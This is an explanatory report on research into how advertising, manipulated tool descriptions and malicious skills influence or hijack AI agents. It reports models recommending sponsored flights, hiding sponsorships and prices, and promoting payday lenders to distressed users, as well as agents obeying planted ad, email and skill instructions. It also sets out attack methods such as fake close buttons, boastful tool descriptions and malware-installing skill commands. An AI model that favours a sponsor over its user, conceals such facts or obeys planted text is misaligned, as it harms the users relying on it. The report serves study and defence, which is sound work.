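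ANGLER had 100 attempts for each model on each website, or 900 per model. Across all five types of attack, it succeeded in 20.4% of attempts, compared with 15.2% for a program that picked attacks at random. The improvement was largest for GPT-4o, from 25.4% to 41.2%. For some models, the improvement may be due to chance. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with the open model Qwen3-VL, ANGLER succeeded in 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0% of attempts, while random attacks had succeeded in 11.6%.

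For ads alone, the results varied enormously between models:

| Model | Engagement rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 29.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 34.8% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.3% | 6.6% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 55.9% | 38.1% |
| All models | 34.6% | 13.9% |

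Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5V-Turbo clicked about equally often, but the attacker was more than four times as likely to succeed against GLM-5V-Turbo. At most one in seven of Sonnet 4.5's clicks led to the harmful act. Counting only clicks would have made the two models look about equally vulnerable.

The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted attacks far better than their predecessors on the same websites, even though the attacker adapted to each model. This is good evidence of progress, but not every recent model did well. Attacks succeeded most often against GLM-5V-Turbo, which dates from 2026.

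A rate of 0.0% also doesn't mean that an attack can never work. If a fifth of each model's 900 attempts used ads, zero successes in those 180 attempts would still be consistent with a true rate as high as about 1.7%, at 95% confidence. An ad network can show the same ad to many more than 180 agents, so even a rate that low could lead to some successful attacks.

REEF may understate the danger for two reasons. Its agents could not leave the website they started on, so the ad led to another page of the same site, while a real ad usually leads to the advertiser's site. About a third of REEF's malicious objectives also needed ten or more actions, which gave the agent many chances to stray from the attack. Typing a password into a fake login page takes far fewer actions. But REEF may also overstate the danger, because ANGLER learned exactly how far each attack had progressed. A real advertiser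 sees clicks and can watch what visitors do on its own page, but usually can't see what an agent does elsewhere.

Even a failed attack can keep an agent from finishing the user's task. The agents in REEF completed 61.9% of their ordinary tasks without attacks and 44.4% under ANGLER's attacks, which include other types besides ads. In TRAP, 639 of the 3,780 runs reached the 35-step limit after the agent encountered the planted text, which suggests that the agents had got stuck in loops.

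### Comparing the studies

The headline rates measure different things. Suppose an agent sees a malicious ad on ten steps of a task, clicks it once, then goes back and finishes the task. Zhang and colleagues would record a success rate of 10%, because their main measure is the share of steps on which the agent clicks. Wang and colleagues and TRAP would both count the whole task as a successful attack. Huang and colleagues would record engagement but not a successful attack.

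The click rate per task can be much higher than the rate per step. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an agent clicked on the pop-up in 10.4% of steps but in 44% of tasks. A small risk at each step adds up over a long task. If an agent has a 10% chance of clicking at each of five independent steps, the chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

AdInject's 94% and REEF's 0.0% therefore shouldn't be read as the start and end of a trend. The wording of the ads and the tasks also differed. GPT-4o clicked in 94% of AdInject's tasks with a screenshot, but in only 56% of REEF's ad trials. Comparing models within REEF is safer, and there engagement fell from 56.3% for GPT-4o to 3.9% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

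None of these ads had to pass a real ad review. Wang and colleagues inserted theirs with their own software and acknowledge that ad platforms may have systems to detect and block such content. Huang and colleagues ran their tests on isolated copies of websites. The most effective ad in AdInject looked like an urgent notice with a fake close button, which a competent reviewer should reject because it would deceive people too. REEF's offers of a shortcut look more like normal advertising and might be harder to spot.

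Wang and colleagues argue that ad review is fairly lenient because the companies involved have a financial interest in running ads. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. The studies measure what happens once the ad is on the page, so estimating the chance and cost of getting it there would require other evidence.

### When the text is in the user's own message

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were much more vulnerable when the attack text came at the end of the user's own instruction. ANGLER succeeded in 32.5% of these attempts against GPT-6.1 Sol. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Huang and colleagues report a success rate of 39.8% in their detailed results but 32.9% in their discussion.

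It's debatable how many of these cases are the model's fault. An agent is supposed to do what the user's message asks, and it may have no good way to tell that someone else wrote the last few lines. But the result suggests the two models resist malicious ads mainly because the text comes from a web page, less because they recognize the request as harmful.

An advertiser can't normally write in the user's message, but the user might paste in an offer from an ad or repeat a sponsored agent's claims. A carelessly written program might also put a web page's contents in that message instead of marking them as a tool result. Ye and colleagues found that models judge a text's role partly by its style, so an ad written like a user's request might gain some of the user's authority. REEF's ads used promotional language, so its results don't settle whether this would work.

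### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic lists advertisements among the parts of a web page that could carry malicious instructions. It tests its browser agent against an adaptive attacker, which it says tries and combines many techniques already known to work. These tests cover planted instructions on web pages in general, so they don't give a separate success rate for attacks through ads.

The figures have improved quickly. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent without additional safeguards succeeded in 50.7% of attempts when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% when it ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. Someone who builds an agent on the same model without equivalent safeguards could therefore face a much higher risk.

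Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July and reported in its system card, the safety report published with the model, that the model's agent safety had improved most against prompt injection. The Decoder reports that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in any of the 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a November system card that also covers prompt injection.

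OpenAI's reports are harder to compare with these. VentureBeat notes that the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks sent directly through the chat and higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. Huang and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-6.1 Sol. The tests used different attacks and models, so neither result shows which route is more vulnerable in general. OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

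The success rate for a single attempt can understate the risk when an attacker can try repeatedly. When Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, operated software through the screen without safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the figure would have reached 86% after ten attempts. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others. Ad campaigns normally give advertisers repeated attempts, and advertisers can run several versions of an ad and keep the one that draws the most clicks.

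## Can payment tilt an agent's choice without giving it an instruction?

A hotel can gain as much by slightly shifting an agent's choices as by hijacking the agent. The agent still compares ten hotels, as the user asked, but picks that one a little more often than it otherwise would. In experiments, a better place on the page, a badge or a single sentence of sales text has caused such shifts. An assistant's own operator can cause much larger ones. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, though a few studies include models from 2026.

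### Position in a list

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop where an agent saw eight products in two rows of four and bought one. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with 500 versions of the page for each. In every version they shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned badges at random. Because each product's position was random, differences in quality can't explain why products sold more in some positions than in others.

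All three models favored the top row but differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. If all the products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often if that product were moved to the middle of the top row.

Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. The effect also persisted when the agents received the products as a ranked list of data with no web page or images, so an agent that uses a shop's programming interface has the same weakness. But a good position may lose its value when the model is updated. When the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the preview version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

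Position mattered less in a simulated market where customers' agents negotiated with agents for restaurants and building contractors. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) listed three identical businesses in search results and varied only their order. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose each position about equally often. However, across the models tested, the first business to send an offer won between 60% and 100% of the time, apparently because agents accepted the first offer that seemed good enough. If a marketplace sold faster delivery of offers, payment could therefore largely decide which business an agent chose.

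### Sponsored labels and badges

A "Sponsored" label made all three models in the mock shop slightly less likely to choose a product. Allouah and colleagues estimated this with a standard model of choice, in which features such as a label raise or lower a product's score. Adding *b* to the score multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by *e*^*b*.

For GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top row added 1.045 to its log-odds of being chosen, which multiplies the odds by *e*^1.045, or 2.84. A product with a 10% chance in the bottom row has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Moving it up raises those odds to 0.316, a chance of 24%. The table applies the same calculation to other changes, each starting from a 10% chance.

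| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Move to the top row with a "Sponsored" label | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The third row is closest to what an advertiser buys. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the better position helped far more than the label hurt. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects nearly canceled out.

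The "Overall Pick" badge is the shop's own endorsement, and the models treated it as strong evidence of quality. If a shop let payment influence which products received the badge, it could sell a large advantage with no sign that it was advertising.

Labels may have a larger effect in other settings. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that a "Sponsored" label reduced the effect of sales-heavy descriptions on the choices GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made between software tools, by 26 and 29 percentage points.

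### Product text written for models

Tuning text for AI systems that answer questions or shop is called generative engine optimization, by analogy with search engine optimization. Allouah and colleagues tested a simple form of it. For each kind of product, they ran 200 shopping trials and picked one item at random. A second model was shown how well the competing products had sold and rewrote the chosen item's description, with instructions not to invent features. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials with every product in the same place.

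The rewritten descriptions raised the item's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a sentence of sales text is worth. They showed models two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added the sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. If that happened at a price 10% higher, the sentence was worth 10% of the original price.

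Six of the wordings each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their value in money ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. For $100 headphones, the weakest of the six was worth $1.60 and the strongest $21.40.

A large premium doesn't prove that a model chose badly, since a claim that 10,000 customers bought a product is useful information if it is true. But one of the largest premiums came from a difference in wording that added no information. One description stated that nine out of ten buyers keep the product, and the other that one in ten returns it.

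If every seller optimizes its text, sellers as a group may gain nothing. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which specially written pages made search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit those of its competitors. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended all of the products less often.

### Fake reviews and credentials

An agent often can't check whether an award or a customer review is real. In Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues let businesses add invented credentials, fabricated reviews or frightening claims about competitors to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more payments to the dishonest businesses. Fake credentials and popularity claims worked especially well on the two open models.

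These results look better than the large premiums that Buecheler and colleagues found, but Buecheler and colleagues mainly tested GPT-4o, which did poorly in both studies. Their products were also identical apart from the added sentence, while customers in Magentic Marketplace wanted particular dishes and amenities, which gave the agents other reasons to choose. The false claims in Magentic Marketplace were also conspicuous, with capital letters and alarming news. A subtler lie, such as one extra award, might work on models that resisted these.

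### When the assistant's operator has a sponsor

The company that runs an assistant can use the assistant's standing instructions to make it favor a sponsor. Unlike the other methods here, this one does use instructions, but they come from someone the model is supposed to obey, and the user normally can't see them. A defense against commands planted in web pages isn't designed to block them. OpenAI's promise of answer independence rules this out for ChatGPT, but it doesn't cover the assistants that many travel sites and shops run themselves.

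Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as travel assistants. The instructions encouraged each model, but didn't require it, to favor certain airlines that paid the company a commission. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or one that cost almost half as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

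On average, the models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well-off (64% of the time) than to those who seemed poorer (49%). They could infer a user's wealth from details such as occupation.

In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time. When models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and they hid the price 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, so a check for false claims would have missed these problems.

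How much to blame the models is debatable, since developers train them to follow the operator's instructions. Wu and colleagues argue that the results show each model's own leaning because their instructions left the choice open. The results of their test with payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, are harder to excuse. The instructions encouraged promoting these lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit. When a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders, but every other model tested did so more than 60% of the time.

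In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open models, including two released in 2026. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, did so 81% of the time, so the problem isn't limited to old models. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

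The same researchers found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models' rate fell to 1.0% and the two OpenAI models' rate fell from 53% to zero. This simple remedy may work because a table puts the two prices side by side. But the user has to think of asking for one, and a price comparison wouldn't help someone in debt decide whether to take out a loan at all.

An operator might also tilt a choice through the questions its assistant asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explores this with simulated shoppers. A hotel assistant could ask whether the user wants a pool, which the sponsor has, and never ask about noise, all without saying anything false.

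### From the agent to the person

When an assistant recommends something and a person decides, they could in principle notice the advertising and discount it. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this at the University of Michigan in *GenAI Advertising*, later published as *Ads that Talk Back*. They built a chatbot that worked product mentions into its answers and chose products to suit the conversation and the user's apparent interests. The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. About a third saw no advertising, a third saw unlabeled advertising, and a third saw advertising with a small "Sponsored" link under each answer.

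Between 67% and 88% of participants shown ads, depending on the group, noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant thought the chatbot was "just giving suggestions." About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it. The GPT-4o version with unlabeled ads received the highest ratings for helpfulness and credibility. Once they knew about the advertising, participants called it manipulative and intrusive.

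In *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) report that many participants felt the AI had influenced their decisions, but people are often poor judges of what influenced them. The study had only about 30 people for each combination of model and advertising, and it measured opinions rather than purchases.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured actual choices in a larger experiment, which asked 2,012 regular readers to pick an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people ignoring the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235b).

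| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

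The detection score is the average share of correct answers when participants named the books they thought the shop had promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Labels and a warning made people better at spotting the promotion but did not significantly change what they chose. The five models did not differ significantly.

It is less clear that the persuasion hurt anyone. Participants could trade their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the rest, whereas a real sponsor may pay because its product would lose a fair comparison.

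*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models clearly moved people's political opinions when told to argue for a side, and had no measurable effect without that instruction. The chatbot that only placed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, likewise changed few choices.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on political opinion remained after a month. Commercial persuasion rarely needs to last that long. The book shop's chatbot spoke to participants while they were deciding, so its influence only had to last until they chose.

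A seller may also meet less resistance than a political campaign, because people already have views on many political questions, but few have a settled opinion about an e-book they have just come across. If an agent makes the purchase, the advertiser doesn't have to persuade a person at all.

### How to measure a small tilt

A researcher can measure a paid item's influence by running the same task with and without it and comparing the agent's choices. If the item is a hotel listing, removing it entirely shows which hotels lost bookings to it. To measure how much its place, label or description alone affected the agent's choices, the researcher can keep the listing and change only that feature.

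The test also has to balance the order of the options. Suppose a model always picks the first of two hotels. If each hotel comes first in half the runs, the model will pick each one half the time and look indifferent between them, when it is actually ignoring their merits. Buecheler and colleagues therefore recommend checking separately for a preference for the first option.

Scoring errors can also obscure the effect. Maier and colleagues used a second model to judge whether each answer recommended the sponsored flight. In their first attempt, the judge used up its word limit on private reasoning and returned nothing. The measured recommendation rate was 4.7%, while the original study implied about 65%.

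Small effects need many runs. Suppose an agent chooses a hotel 20% of the time without the paid element, and a researcher wants to detect a rise to 22%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect (the 5% level) and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The number of runs needed in each arm, with and without the paid element, is approximately:

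n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two standards. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.22:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 6,500

The researcher therefore needs about 13,000 runs in total. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take only about 290 runs in each arm, because the required number falls with the square of the difference.

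Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. If both runs in a pair use the same hotels in the same order, the agent will often make the same choice twice, and only the pairs that differ reveal an effect. The researcher needs roughly 7.84 × D ÷ (p₂ − p₁)² pairs, where D is the share of pairs in which the agent chose the hotel in one run but not the other. If D is 6%, about 1,200 pairs are enough. If the two runs are unrelated, D is about 33% and the researcher needs 6,500 pairs, so pairing doesn't reduce the number.

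With 200 runs in each arm and no gain from pairing, a test can reliably detect a rise from 20% only if the rise is about 12 percentage points or more. The rewrites that made no significant difference in Allouah and colleagues' study may therefore have had real but smaller effects. Salvi and colleagues had about 400 people in each group, too few to tell whether the 22.4% on the search page was above chance.

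A large sample also can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. Thousands of runs of one hotel search give a precise estimate of the effect in that search, but it may differ in another city or with other hotels.

An advertiser or a platform can detect such a tilt much more easily than a user can. If agents make a million bookings on a site and a hotel's share rises from 20% to 22%, the hotel gains 20,000 bookings, but each user sees only one booking, which looks reasonable.

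### Where does legitimate persuasion end?

Advertisers can make a reasonable case for reaching agents. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) notes that advertising could help pay for assistants that are costly to run. It can also help a new hotel with few reviews, which an agent looking only at ratings might never consider. And if agents filter out all advertising, the websites they read may lose income. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a three-way conflict in which publishers want people to see their ads, assistant companies earn nothing from showing those ads, and users would rather not see them.

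Users object because the agent is supposed to be on their side. Shoppers expect a salesperson to favor the shop's products, but they would feel cheated if a friend they had sent to buy something took a commission. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) asks whether a model might also slant its answer to a political question toward a party that had paid the company.

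Existing consumer law covers part of this problem. Wu and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission treats a ranking as deceptive if it appears objective but secretly depends on payment. They also draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which require speakers to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the listener needs. By these standards, an assistant that leaves out a sponsorship or a higher price is at fault even if everything it says is true.

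Disclosure, the usual remedy, looks too weak here. About half of the people shown a "Sponsored" link in the Michigan study missed it, and labels barely changed what people chose in the book experiment. Someone who lets an agent do the booking may never see a label.

A stricter rule would let payment bring a hotel to the agent's attention but not affect how the agent compares it with others. This is hard to achieve with models that favor the top row, because putting a hotel there to get it noticed also improves its chances in the comparison. The paired test is a practical way to apply the rule. If the agent books the €120 hotel without the paid placement and a worse one at €140 with it, the user pays €20 more a night because of the placement.

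## Can tools and add-ons carry paid content into an agent?

An agent looking for a hotel may have several search tools available, and the one it calls determines which hotels it sees and in what order. A company that wants more bookings can therefore try to make agents pick its tool. It can also change how an agent works by publishing a skill, an installable package of instructions and files that teaches an agent a task.

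### From description to result

*MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent chooses and uses an MCP tool. For the Lisbon booking, the program around the model would send it the user's request and the name and description of every available tool. The model would pick a hotel search tool and supply the city, dates and price limit, and the tool's server would return a list of hotels.

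The model receives only the tool's name, description and required inputs, all of which the tool's owner writes. It never receives the code on the server.

Someone can pay for influence or tamper with what happens at every step of finding and using a tool. A tool directory could sell higher placement, which would affect what people install. The tool's owner can put sales text in its description. A request to the tool gives the user's details to whoever runs the server, and the result can contain advertisements, as *Ads for Agents* found on some servers.

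Publishers can list most of the tools and skills below for free. A tool or skill becomes paid content when someone pays to promote it or it carries a sponsor's message. The free ones are still relevant because a promoted tool would enter an agent's context in the same way.

### How far wording alone moves the choice

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 requests from a standard test of tool use and offered models two copies of the tool each request needed. The copies worked identically, but one had an edited description. They ran each request with the copies in both orders because order alone had a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the copy listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%.

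For each model, the table gives the share of requests in which it correctly used the edited copy and the share in which it correctly used the original. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because a model sometimes called both.

| What the edited description added | GPT-4.1 (edited / original) | Qwen2.5-7B (edited / original) |
|---|---|---|
| A claim to be the most effective tool, with advice to use it whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
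| A claim of active maintenance | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| A claim that OpenAI trusts it | 55.2% / 42.2% | 39.0% / 36.8% |
| A claim of over 100,000 users | 57.9% / 45.0% | 38.2% / 37.8% |
| All of these, plus a longer text and a usage example | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

One boastful sentence made both models use a tool more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical one. Training a model to reason before it answers didn't help. In a larger test, OpenAI's o4-mini used the copy with the boastful sentence in 87.2% of cases and never correctly used the original alongside it.

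These users would have lost nothing, since the copies did the same job. The experiment therefore shows how wording affects the choice between equivalent tools, and wording may matter less when one tool is clearly better. But nearly equivalent tools are probably common for services such as weather reports and web search. *BiasBusters* (2025) also found biased choices between equivalent tools. The bias was smaller in larger models, but rewording the developer's instructions only changed which tools the models favored.

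Wang, Li and colleagues tested a more competitive case, in which six servers offered the same service. Their tests covered eight kinds of service and five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They assumed that each server would win 16.7% of requests without manipulation. A server whose description began with a blunt claim to be the best in the world won 100% in almost every setting.

Because a reviewer might notice such a claim, the researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite descriptions in four advertising styles and then tone them down over several rounds. Tools with these descriptions were chosen for an average of 22% of requests with GPT-4o, the lowest rate, and 92% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the highest. Appeals to expert opinion worked best overall. Other models flagged 37.5% of the blunt descriptions as suspicious, 10% of the unedited originals and at most 5% of the toned-down advertisements.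 A registry that used this check would therefore reject honest descriptions more often than toned-down advertisements.

The averages are less precise than they look. Each result for a given model and service came from ten requests with the same descriptions, and many came out at exactly 0% or 100%, so the ten requests gave little more information than one. The 16.7% baseline also assumes that order doesn't affect a model's choice, but Faghih and colleagues found that it does.

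Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that such manipulation could shift more than $200,000 a year among web search tools, but they made an arithmetic error. For the most widely used tool, they assume 170,000 installations, of which 1% pay for ten searches a day at $5 per thousand:

170,000 × 0.01 × 10 × 0.005 × 365 ≈ $31,000

They report $310,250. The financial incentive in 2025 was probably much smaller than they suggest, although it would grow with the number of agents that pay for tools.

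As with product descriptions, manipulation may lose its value when every seller does it. In one test, models chose among eight time-telling servers, six with manipulated names or descriptions and two with plain ones. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a plain server every time, while GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose a manipulated one.

### Getting onto the shortlist

An agent with access to thousands of tools may not receive every tool's description. Software can first pick the tools whose descriptions most resemble the request, and a tool's owner can also write its description to get it picked at this step. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, includes tool descriptions packed with hundreds of common search terms among those threats. Website owners used the same trick on early search engines.

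Naming a trusted provider doesn't fully protect the user. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) examines cases where the user wants one company's tool but the agent's software selects an attacker's instead. The attacker only has to imitate the tool's name, description or input format, because the software isn't required to check that the tool comes from the intended provider. A booking company could use this to capture requests meant for a better-known rival, and the user might not notice because they would still get a list of hotels.

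### Descriptions that interfere with other tools

A tool's description enters the agent's context even if the agent never calls the tool, so it can affect how the agent uses other tools. For example, the description of a free currency converter might contain an instruction about which hotel service to use. If the agent follows it, the record of its actions will show a call to an ordinary hotel service, with no sign that the converter influenced the choice.

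*MCPXKIT* (2025) tested attacks in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses other, harmless tools. These attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time, as did descriptions that claimed their tool was the best option. This suggests that adding even a minor tool gives its owner some influence over the rest of the agent's work.

A tool's owner can also plant an advertisement, an instruction or a false fact in its results, and a skilled attacker can imitate the formatting that separates a result from the rest of the context.

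### The email tool that copied every message

A tool can also harm its user without influencing the model. In September 2025, a developer published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The package let agents send email through Postmark, an email service for companies. Postmark had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm. According to Koi Security, the company that discovered the problem, the developer had copied code that Postmark published elsewhere under the same name.

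The first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to September 17, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. The emails could include invoices and password reset messages.

Koi Security describes a tool that developers had come to rely on every day. However, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says that the developer uploaded it on September 15, only two days before the malicious version. If that date is right, people probably trusted the package more for its familiar name than for its record.

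OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the entry in a public database of harmful packages, appeared on September 26, nine days after the malicious version. The developer deleted the package after Koi Security contacted them. But deletion doesn't remove installed copies, and The Stack advised users to uninstall the package and replace any passwords or keys that might have leaked.

A model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented this theft, because the agent sent the email it was supposed to send and the theft happened in code it couldn't see. The package was also harmless at the time when most reviews happen, so a registry that checks only new packages would have approved it.

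### ClawHavoc

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026. It runs on the user's computer, often with access to files, email and cryptocurrency wallets. Users extend it with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is mostly written instructions, so its publisher can ask the agent to do almost anything the user could do.

In February 2026, Koi Security found that criminals were using ClawHub to distribute malware. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw assistant audited all 2,857 skills then on the site and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. According to SC Media, 335 of them seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi Security called ClawHavoc. CyberInsider reports that the skills imitated finance, cryptocurrency, media and productivity tools.

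Many of the skills included instructions for the agent or the user to install supposedly required software by running a command. The command downloaded a program that steals passwords and other data. The most effective ad in AdInject used a similar trick, presenting a click as a step the task required.

Later counts were higher. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that researchers had tied 1,184 packages to 12 accounts by February 5, and that one account had published 677 of them. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub at the time. OpenClaw's developers admitted they couldn't review so many submissions promptly, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware*.

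### Are skills more dangerous than web pages?

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of attacking a personal agent. It used 120 scenarios in realistic workplaces, such as a software team's files, email and chat records. In each scenario, the attacker could plant text in only one place, either a skill file, an email or a web page. The agent then worked through a conversation of up to 64 turns. An attack succeeded only if the agent fully carried out the harmful action, such as putting secret data in an outgoing email. The researchers ran every scenario three times and counted the majority result.

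| Model and agent framework | Skill | Email | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 on OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 on OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
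| GPT-5.1 on OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Average | 69.4% | 60.5% | 38.4% |

The average includes Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times. For the five models on OpenClaw alone, the averages are 75.5% for skills, 60.5% for email and 43.0% for web pages.

All five models on OpenClaw were most vulnerable to attacks through skills and least vulnerable to attacks through web pages. Wei and colleagues attribute this to trust, because the agent treats a skill file as its operating procedure and a web page as outside material. The framework also matters, since on Nanobot, a lighter program for running agents, email attacks succeeded more often than skill attacks against the same model.

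The comparison is limited because the researchers refined the attacks separately for each route, so it compares the best skill attacks they could write with their best web attacks, not the same text in both. The models tested also predate the leading models of late 2026. An attacker has to get a skill installed before it can do anything, while a web advertisement can reach agents whose users have never heard of the advertiser. Buying promotion in a skill marketplace could give an attacker both wide reach and high trust.

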